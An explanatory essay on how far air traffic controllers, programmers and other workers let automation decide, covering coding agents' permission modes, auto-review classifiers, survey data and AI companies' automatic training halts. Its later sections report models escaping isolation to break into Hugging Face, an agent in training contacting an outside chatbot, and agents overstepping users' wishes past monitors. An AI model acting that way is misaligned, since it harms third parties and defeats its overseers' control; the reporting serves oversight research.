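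IFATCA also wants controllers to be able to manage their airspace safely if the tools fail. This requirement would rule out the arrangement that NASA's participants liked best, in which they supervised about twice today's traffic. A provider that followed it couldn't use the tools to handle more traffic than controllers could manage without them, although extra capacity is one of the main reasons to buy them.

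Providers also want people in charge, but they mean something different by it. In CANSO's *Automate to illuminate*, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who works for the Austrian provider and chairs CANSO's human performance group, argues that automation should "never take accountability away from operators or supervisors". IFATCA wants accountability to follow control. The two positions are compatible as long as the controller really decides. They conflict when a level 6 tool sends a bad clearance while the controller is busy elsewhere, because CANSO's principle leaves the controller accountable and IFATCA's moves at least part of the blame to somebody else. Trampitsch-Vink may not have had this case in mind, since she was discussing automation in general, with examples such as predicting fatigue.

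Baumgartner calls the failure to address liability perhaps the "biggest elephant in the room". IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024) insists that only people can be responsible and that only people decide how to delegate authority to technology. Its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) would divide responsibility among designers, manufacturers, regulators, providers and operators according to what each of them controlled and knew. That is fair, but hard to do quickly after an accident involving several companies, each with its own lawyers. IFATCA thinks that, until responsibility is settled, controllers should be free not to use an AI tool.

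### What the law means by human oversight

EASA sorts AI in aviation into four levels. At level 0 it processes information with no link to decisions, and at level 1 it assists people, including with their decisions. At level 2 it can decide and act under human oversight, and at level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The tipping point therefore lies near the step from level 1 to level 2. EASA proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. It warns that a human "in the loop" also needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. EASA suggests that regulators ask who is responsible when advanced automation decides, but it does not answer that question itself.

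These proposals respond to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Among other things, people must be able to monitor such a system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a level 6 tool with a usable veto could comply. Its requirements don't apply directly to a controller's tool, however. Aviation rule-makers need only take them "into account", according to *Article 108*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, and EASA is turning them into specifications of its own.

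Companies in other industries will have to wait too. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed two deadlines. By October they had published only one standard, on quality management, so companies still have little guidance on what adequate oversight looks like in practice.

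The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand on 30 November 2026, when he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports his warning of a "dangerous tipping point", by which he meant AI that improves itself without human direction. This differs from Bekier's tipping point and is a much larger concern than who directs an airliner. In both cases, though, "control" could mean approving each action, being able to veto one, or being able to switch the system off. A government could therefore sign up to the principle and still allow machines to make nearly every decision.

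### A handover in stages

Other licensed professions could hand over decisions a step at a time. Utah already lets an AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. In an invented example, a state goes further and lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

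On the ten-level scale, the AI starts at level 5 and moves to about level 7 with the 101st patient, skipping level 6, where a person has a limited time to veto each decision. Trampitsch-Vink recommends a similar approach, which builds trust with limited recommendations before expanding the tool's role. This approach also answers the main objection to surveys about imaginary tools, because people can look at the machine's record before they have to accept its decisions.

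But the record will be short. If the first 100 prescriptions are all fine, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 good ones it could still be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for an acne cream. To show with the same confidence that a machine gets no more than one conflict in 100,000 wrong, it would have to solve about 300,000 without an error, which would take the controller in the model 300 years. Simulators and recorded traffic could provide that many conflicts faster, but not the unexpected events of a live sector.

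A scheme like this would also be better evidence of what a state and its patients will accept than of what doctors will. Patients go straight to the AI, so no doctor has to give up existing patients, and probably few dermatologists enjoy treating routine acne. Prescriptions that doctors care about would be a harder test of doctors' acceptance.

### Three explanations that predict different things about AI

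Apart from doubts about reliability, the aviation evidence leaves three main explanations for the drop in acceptance. Acceptance may drop because people are personally liable, because they lose work they value, or because someone else takes away their authority. The invented cases below separate these explanations. In each, the tool is reliable and acts without asking.

| Case | If liability causes the drop | If loss of valued work causes it | If having authority taken away causes it |
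|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital orders doctors to let an AI handle routine renewals, and its maker accepts all liability | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Doctors may choose to let an AI handle routine renewals, but stay liable for its errors | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Programmers may choose to let an AI agent do the design work they most enjoy, and nobody is personally liable | Accept | Refuse | Accept |

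NASA's simulation offers some support for the liability explanation, since participants gave their highest rating to the condition that made the automation responsible for keeping aircraft separated. The model and the outsiders' answers are evidence against it. If liability is the main cause, most programmers should have no tipping point, and doctors should lose theirs once the law shifts the blame to someone else.

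Loss of valued work fits Bekier's interviews, in which controllers enjoyed solving problems and disliked quiet shifts. It may also help to explain why CORA, which only gave advice, didn't catch on, since a tool that supplies the answer takes away the problem-solving even if the controller can reject it. If this explanation is right, the task matters more than the level of automation, and people would happily give an AI agent complete authority over the paperwork but resent even a suggestion about the part they love. The outsiders are a problem for this explanation too, because they had no such attachment to the work.

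The third explanation has the best direct evidence. De Rooij's controllers gave the automation 77% of the flight time when they could choose the flights and take them back, but most rejected the idea of giving it a whole region. The Swedish controllers rated a machine that could take control from them as low as one that decided without them. Amaldi, Quercioli and Smoker, in *Digitalisation*, argue from the views of people across aviation that automation succeeds only when those who introduce it manage the power relations that influence acceptance. They treat "resistance to change" as a myth that hides real complaints about tools that don't work as promised. Their theory is hard to test, though, because it includes power exercised by persuading people to want what suits somebody else, so controllers would confirm it whether they refused a tool or welcomed it.

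Most pilots accept TCAS, even though they never asked for it and it takes the decision out of their hands. Perhaps people accept this more readily in an emergency. AI agents offer a better test than aviation of whether having a choice affects acceptance, because a programmer can often switch the same agent between asking for approval and acting alone, and an employer can also choose the setting for everybody.

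## How far developers and other workers let AI agents decide

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, writes and runs software on the user's own computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before changing a file or running a command. This is management by consent, level 5 on the ten-level scale. Users could turn off the requests at any time, for one kind of command or for all of them. Its users are mostly programmers, who should barely have a tipping point if fear of liability causes it.

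### What users do with the choice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of data on this choice. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. With approvals off, the agent works at about level 7, because users find out what it did by watching it or reading the result.

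Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops. Anthropic thinks that people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble. That makes sense, since somebody who has just approved a step has little reason to interrupt it. De Rooij's controllers did something similar when they delegated most of their flight time and took some flights back.

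These users are unusual, though. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Part of the rise may therefore come from those people leaving rather than from users changing their minds. Even these heavy users kept some approvals in more than half of their sessions.

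Still, the trend is the opposite of what Bekier and Molesworth found when 40 people tried an automated tool and then wanted less automation than before. A programmer who turns approvals off has usually had weeks to see how the agent behaves, while those 40 people had one exercise.

Claude Code also hands decisions back to users. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Europe's planners want air traffic control systems to do something similar by 2045. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, but a tool that asks when it is unsure gives people a reason to let it work uninterrupted the rest of the time.

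By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with every permission request switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some 62% of users had at least once either done this or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About half of command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

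OpenAI saw the same habits among users of its agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a default mode in which Codex worked freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and asked before doing anything outside it. Frustrated users switched to a mode without the sandbox, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do.

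Programmers who can hand over the decision often do, and these figures don't appear to show a sharp drop between levels 5 and 6. But the figures record settings and clicks, and a person can click "approve" for reasons that have little to do with trust.

### Approving without reading

Users approve 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code makes, but they reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval before starting a task. MUFASA's controllers rejected about a third of the advisories they received, so a plan is probably the closer equivalent of a controller's solution to a conflict, while a single command is more like the keystroke that sends it. The comparison is loose, because users can reject a plan by typing a sentence or two, and may do so when the plan is nearly right. Still, people who approve almost every command evidently want a say in the approach.

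Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to find out how closely people read permission requests. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

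The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company's database is at stake, and the 13.6% may be too low for real work. This can't explain why they got worse during the session, since they had just as little to lose at the start. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to replace these requests with software, but the decline fits researchers' long-standing finding that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it.

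Programmers give a more favourable account of how carefully they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

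Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes don't always check its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests without looking closely, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

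Approving an agent's requests without reading them can be a reasonable use of time. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and each takes ten seconds to read properly, or about 17 minutes a day in total. If one request in 5,000 would do damage, the programmer meets one about every 50 working days and would spend about 14 hours reading to catch it. Skipping the reading makes sense if the damage would take less than 14 hours to repair, but not if the command would publish customers' medical records.

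Programmers say they check more carefully when more is at stake. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% said they gave closer scrutiny to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But the testers missed obviously dangerous commands, and Wu and colleagues found that developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The 14-hour bargain probably explains some of these approvals, and fatigue explains the rest.

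The formal level of automation is a poor guide to who decides. If a programmer approves an agent's work without reading it, the agent makes the decision, though the programmer gets the blame if it is wrong.

Users may want to keep authority that they barely use. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. It compared approval of each action, automated review, and rules that users set in advance. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so those decisions came back to them later in the day. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the rules stopped fewer of the actions in which the agent overstepped than either alternative did, and a person had explicitly approved most of those that got through.

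### Handing the approval to another machine

Both companies responded by adding automatic checks, software that can block, pause or approve an action in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the three stages of Claude Code's version, "auto mode". Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go straight ahead. So do edits inside the project the user is working on, because programmers keep a record of every version and can go back to an earlier one. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a second AI model that decides whether the user authorised it.

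The second model sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first checks each action quickly, erring towards blocking, then checks any flagged action more slowly. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

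Anthropic found that the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In the study with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, many more than the testers did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

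Codex's check, Auto-review, has a similar design. In an example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, but the check approved 713 of them. In four of the remaining seven cases, Codex found a safer way by itself, which left three for the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the work OpenAI's staff do in the Codex desktop app now runs in this mode.

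The ten-level scale doesn't cover this arrangement because it assumes a single machine. Here the user gives up the decision to a separate system with a narrower job, rather than to the agent carrying out the task. People who wouldn't trust an agent to judge its own actions might accept this. It could also suit controllers, if a second, independent program had to approve a clearance before a level 6 tool could send it.

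The usage figures can't show whether programmers like the arrangement, though, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August, and most people leave defaults alone. Rates of automatic approval are sure to rise, but they will be worse evidence of what users want than the rates from before the change, when people had to choose to stop the requests.

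### Where developers say they would stop

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of 448 developers at Microsoft, is the closest equivalent among programmers to a survey of controllers. It placed each answer on a five-level scale. At the third level, the AI does the work but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it, which matches level 5 on the ten-level scale. At the fourth, the AI goes ahead unless the developer steps in, which covers levels 6 and 7. Controllers' support falls between levels 5 and 6.

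In 74% of 1,535 answers, each about one task, developers also would not let AI act without their approval. In another 10%, they would let it decide if they kept a veto, and in 16%, they would let it run by itself.

At least half of the answers accepted AI that does the work subject to approval, and about a quarter accepted AI that does it without approval. Acceptance therefore drops when the AI takes over the decision, but up to half of the answers had already stopped at an earlier level, such as suggestions only, so it seems to fall in steps. Among the developers' answers that accepted AI acting without approval, more chose full automation than a human veto. Perhaps a veto is unattractive because it saves the work of approving but still requires somebody to watch.

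The figures depend heavily on interpretation. Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle, but didn't ask them to choose a level. Three AI models then assigned a level to each answer by fixed rules. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the models, so the sorting is probably sound, but a developer who wrote "AI should do my testing" may not have thought about approval. About 8% of answers fell between two levels, and the researchers counted these at the lower one. They also left out 412 people who had written nothing of substance, who may well have cared least.

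Developers at Microsoft don't need a licence to do their jobs, so the drop is evidence against liability as the main cause. Accountability did affect whether they let AI produce the work, and those who felt more responsible for a task were less willing. One explained that approving code "puts my name on it". Once developers had accepted AI-made work, feeling responsible had no clear effect on whether they insisted on signing it off.

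Developers were less willing to let AI decide on tasks they identified with strongly, and more willing when the task was demanding. If 26% of answers would let AI decide on a typical task, the share would be roughly 22% for a task the developer identified with one standard deviation more strongly than usual, and about 30% for one that was one standard deviation more demanding. One developer who loved coding would still hand it over because "there is simply too much work to do". These results support the idea that people refuse to give up work they value, though the effects are small.

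All the researchers' measures of the tasks and the developers together explain only 6.5% of the variation in who will let an AI agent decide, about as little as controllers' trust and job satisfaction explained in Bekier's thesis. Once the model also accounts for each person's general leaning, it explains 54%. So developers differ a lot, and fairly consistently, for reasons that nobody has identified.

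Wu and colleagues found much the same when they asked developers how much independence they gave their agents. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation and differences between activities for only 2%. Still, 53% of respondents gave agents a lot of independence in testing, compared with 34% in planning. The lower figure for planning fits the number of plans that Claude Code users send back. Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in over risky commands. Similarly, the students who fought with IJtsma and colleagues' tool did so because they "had another plan".

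The Microsoft answers are also older than they look. Their numbers match those in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) so exactly that both must come from the same survey of 860 Microsoft developers in July 2025. Around that time, 31% of respondents to Stack Overflow's annual developer survey used AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers with more AI experience were more willing to let it decide, so developers are probably willing to let it decide more now.

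### More use, less trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that use of AI tools had risen while trust in them had fallen, a good example of how stated and observed acceptance can differ. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reported that only 14% used agents daily and 38% had no plans to use them. About 87% worried about whether agents get things right.

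By April 2026, 40% of developers in the follow-up used agents every day, according to a copy of Stack Overflow's results on the site traeai. Some of those who had no plans to use agents in July 2025 were presumably using them nine months later. If so, their survey answers were poor predictors of what they would do, and the same could be true of controllers who refuse tools they haven't seen. But these are different groups of people, and none is a random sample. Our World in Data points out that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey. People can also use an agent every day and still approve each thing it does, so more use doesn't mean that more people let it decide.

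### Workers in other jobs

There is much less evidence from outside software about who decides. The broadest survey is *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), in which Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that they do themselves. For each task, workers first considered whether they enjoyed it and feared for their job. They then imagined an AI that could do the task completely and rated how much they wanted it to, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

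The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Few tasks drew strong feelings either way, with 7% averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. Most people who welcomed automation did so partly to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, where people tend to like the part that AI would take, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above the midpoint. Across all jobs, workers wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was modest (−0.28). This is about as strong as the Microsoft study's evidence that people resist automation because they would lose work they value.

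Shao and colleagues also report that in 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. But the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers show what workers thought would work rather than how much authority they wanted to share. "Equal partnership" stands for "moderate collaboration needed", the middle of five options, which people often choose when they aren't sure. Workers did ask for more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary in 47.5% of tasks. They may have wanted to stay in charge, or they may know things about their jobs that the experts don't.

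Neither question in the Stanford survey varies who decides while keeping the tool the same, so the survey can't identify a tipping point. It does suggest that reliability matters a lot. Among the 28% of workers who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI at work, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or abilities, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities.

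Medicine should be the best test because it is the closest match to air traffic control. The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,200 doctors in late 2024 and found that two-thirds used AI at work, up from 38% a year earlier. Asked where AI could help most, 57% chose reducing administrative work. Bekier's interviewees similarly wanted to be rid of dull tasks. But the association asked doctors how they used AI, not how much they would let it decide, so a doctor who lets AI draft a letter and one who would let it choose a drug could have given the same answer.

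### Experiments on advice from algorithms

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem for years, in which volunteers choose between a person's judgement and a formula's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the reluctance to rely on the formula in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In most of their experiments, participants could earn a bonus for accurately forecasting how well business students had done, based on the students' applications. First, some participants watched a statistical model make predictions, some made their own, some did both, and some did neither. Then everyone chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

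People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even though many of them had seen it beat the human forecasters. Seeing it make any mistakes put them off, though they forgave similar or larger mistakes in people. This could explain why some people want less automation after a short trial, because even the few errors a good tool makes matter a lot to someone who expected none.

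The same three researchers then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' test scores and could use either their own forecasts or a model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three-quarters did when they could adjust each one by up to ten points. People who could adjust each forecast by only two points were almost as willing to use the model.

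This result is the clearest experimental support for the idea that people mind losing authority, because the model and its errors stayed the same and only the participants' say over the result changed. It also fits the behavior of Claude Code users, who approve 97% of requests but mostly keep some requests switched on. People seem to value even a small amount of control highly, whether or not they use it. A designer of controllers' tools might therefore gain more from adding a simple, obvious way to amend the machine's solution than from making that solution slightly more accurate.

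Other experiments found that people were quite willing to take advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate something, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and asked for a final answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guessed 160 pounds, saw advice of 180 and settled on 170 had moved halfway. People moved further when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

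The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants kept the final answer, as a controller does at level 4, and hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst's participants had to either commit to the model's forecasts or do without them. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms was weaker among experts and when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts in national security, the participants most like controllers, discounted the algorithm's advice more than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

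Later work suggests that the task matters more than the average preference. Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 responses and found a mild overall preference for people over AI. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't require attention to someone's individual circumstances, as in detecting fraud. They preferred a person when either condition failed, as in therapy or a job interview. Keeping two aircraft apart doesn't require that kind of attention, so by this account controllers should come to accept AI if they believe it does the job better. But in almost all of these studies, people chose an adviser or a judge for a single case. Few of the studies involved people giving up a task they had trained for years to do.

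### Mistakes that programmers can undo

The ease of undoing commands may be a big reason why programmers so readily let agents run them. If an agent breaks a program, its user can usually restore an earlier version in a few seconds. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its service for software developers were irreversible. The estimate came from an AI model's judgement of each action, and in many cases Anthropic couldn't tell what happened next, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most actions would still be reversible. An air traffic controller can't undo a clearance in this way once an aircraft has descended into another's path.

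Programmers' refusals support this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of request, but 61.7% would never let it have sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it full control of the machine. When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would persuade them to give agents more independence, more than half of the answers were requests for limits on what agents can do, a better view of what they are doing, or ways to undo it. In the Microsoft study, people kept design and planning to themselves partly because mistakes there are hard to reverse.

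In practice, people follow these principles less closely. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 21% often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without looking closely, though nobody can undo the exposure once an agent has read a password or sent it to someone else. So being able to undo mistakes probably makes people more willing to hand over decisions, but they seem to carry the habit over to the few actions they can't undo. An agency that wanted controllers to get used to a level 6 tool on harmless tasks, such as routine handovers, should expect some of that habit to carry over to riskier tasks.

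Unlike controllers, programmers also chose their own tools, at least until recently. A programmer who turns off approvals on their own laptop is exercising authority and can turn them back on later. The usage data therefore fit the authority explanation well, but they are a weak test of it because they include hardly anyone who had the change forced on them.

That is starting to change, as some employers now choose the setting. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were drifting towards switching off all the checks. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made it the default for all 550 employees. If people mainly object to having authority taken away, some of those 550 should resent a setting that many programmers choose for themselves. Anthropic reports the employers' reasons for the change but not their programmers' opinions of it.

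## Whether AI companies let automatic checks overrule their staff

Garner Health's managers put their staff on auto mode and can take them off it at any time. Managers who let software overrule their own decisions would give up much more control. AI developers are the best place to look for examples, because the leading ones have published rules for what they will do if one of their models becomes dangerous.

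### Checks on users, on staff and on leaders

Developers routinely run automatic checks on their users. A filter reads each request and blocks any that look like, for example, an attempt to make a biological weapon. The user can't overrule the filter, but the developer can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, allows trusted users to get exemptions from the filters. OpenAI reserves its strongest hacking and biology abilities for vetted experts in two programmes, Daybreak and Rosalind, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The developer loses some sales and goodwill by running such checks, but it keeps all of its authority.

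Many software teams run automatic tests on every proposed change to their code and block the change if a test fails. Programmers have worked this way for years without much complaint, perhaps because they write the tests themselves and a failed test usually means a real mistake. On GitHub, where a large share of programmers keep their code, the blocking rules don't apply to a project's administrators unless someone ticks a box to include them.

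OpenAI generally requires its employees to use Auto-review with Codex, so its heavy use inside the company is weak evidence of what the staff want.

A rule that a certain test result halts a release would be a check on leaders if nobody in the company, including the chief executive, could waive it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published such a rule.

### Stopping a training run

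OpenAI made its checks on staff much more automatic in the second half of 2026, after an accident. In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a new procedure in which software pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. People still make the decision, but OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

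On 20 September an agent in training managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. Software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took 2.5 hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

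Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a written safety argument before any major reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and reward. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines would also pause training automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This is management by exception, in which the machine stops unless a person steps in.

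In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the next step, in which work stops automatically as soon as monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and also if the switch itself breaks down. A faster switch alone would probably have made little difference in September, because most of the 2.5 hours was presumably spent deciding whether to stop.

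OpenAI gave these checks only the power to stop a run, which is much easier to hand over than the power to let one go ahead. Ten false alarms that each hold up a run for half an hour add up to five hours of delay, and people decide afterwards whether to restart. Similarly, pilots accept TCAS and Auto GCAS partly because both act rarely and then hand control back. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

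### Who decides at a danger threshold

The three companies define thresholds for dangerous abilities and say what should happen when a model reaches one. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

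Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

The September guidelines are tougher on leaders. By 卜's account, a second staff member must look for flaws in the argument for safety and write a dissenting report. The head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. I know of no stronger limit on leaders in the three companies' published rules, but people hold the vetoes, and a chief executive can presumably replace those people. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

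Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. If their case rests largely on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust's members hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Outside reviewers can criticise a report in public but can't block anything.

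The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal governance body to judge the case for a model's safety adequate before general release.

| Company | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Automatic step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | None for releases |
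| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group; for training runs, the team responsible | Leadership; for training runs, several senior reviewers with a veto each | Training pauses after an unanswered alert or contact with the internet |
| Google DeepMind | The teams that write the safety case | An internal governance body | None for releases |

Anthropic comes closest to a check on leaders in its recommendations for the whole industry. It suggests that once AI can automate AI research, controls should keep staff "up to and including the company's CEO" from getting around the rules on using the models. These controls would stop a chief executive from misusing a model, but not from releasing one too early. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

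### What happened when a rule came due

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came fairly close to an automatic halt. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic then loosened the policy in several steps and gave a reason for each.

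Until October 2024, Anthropic's rules automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. The company then concluded that models at that level didn't need those safeguards, and changed the rule to require only more testing. Anthropic (2026) also lists cases where the company fell short of its own rules, including a set of tests that it finished three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the deadline to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse.

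Another change, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. This was eight days before the company first switched on the stricter protections. Anthropic said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger was large numbers of users tricking the model into helping them. But it switched on the protections as a precaution, before it had established that its new model needed them, so it also went further than its policy required.

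The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reports that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It later clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

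These are respectable reasons, and some of the early rules were guesses. But a company that disliked being bound by rules would have much the same record, so it's hard for outsiders to tell which motive a company had.

Software can't automatically halt a release at a threshold partly because nobody has a good enough test for when a model has reached it, so people have to argue about it. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". One way to meet the current threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automation. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the rate. No instrument measures that directly, and Anthropic has revised the definition twice since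 February.

OpenAI's earlier rule was not to release any model of more than "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had released a similar model, according to Fortune (2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would tell the public.

In August 2026, though, OpenAI did pause some work after finding preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and held back many other Astra workloads until they met stricter security rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing at this point, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. But the framework's wording calls for sufficient safeguards during development,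 so leaders must judge what is sufficient. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so fear of a second accident may have influenced the decision as much as the threshold did.

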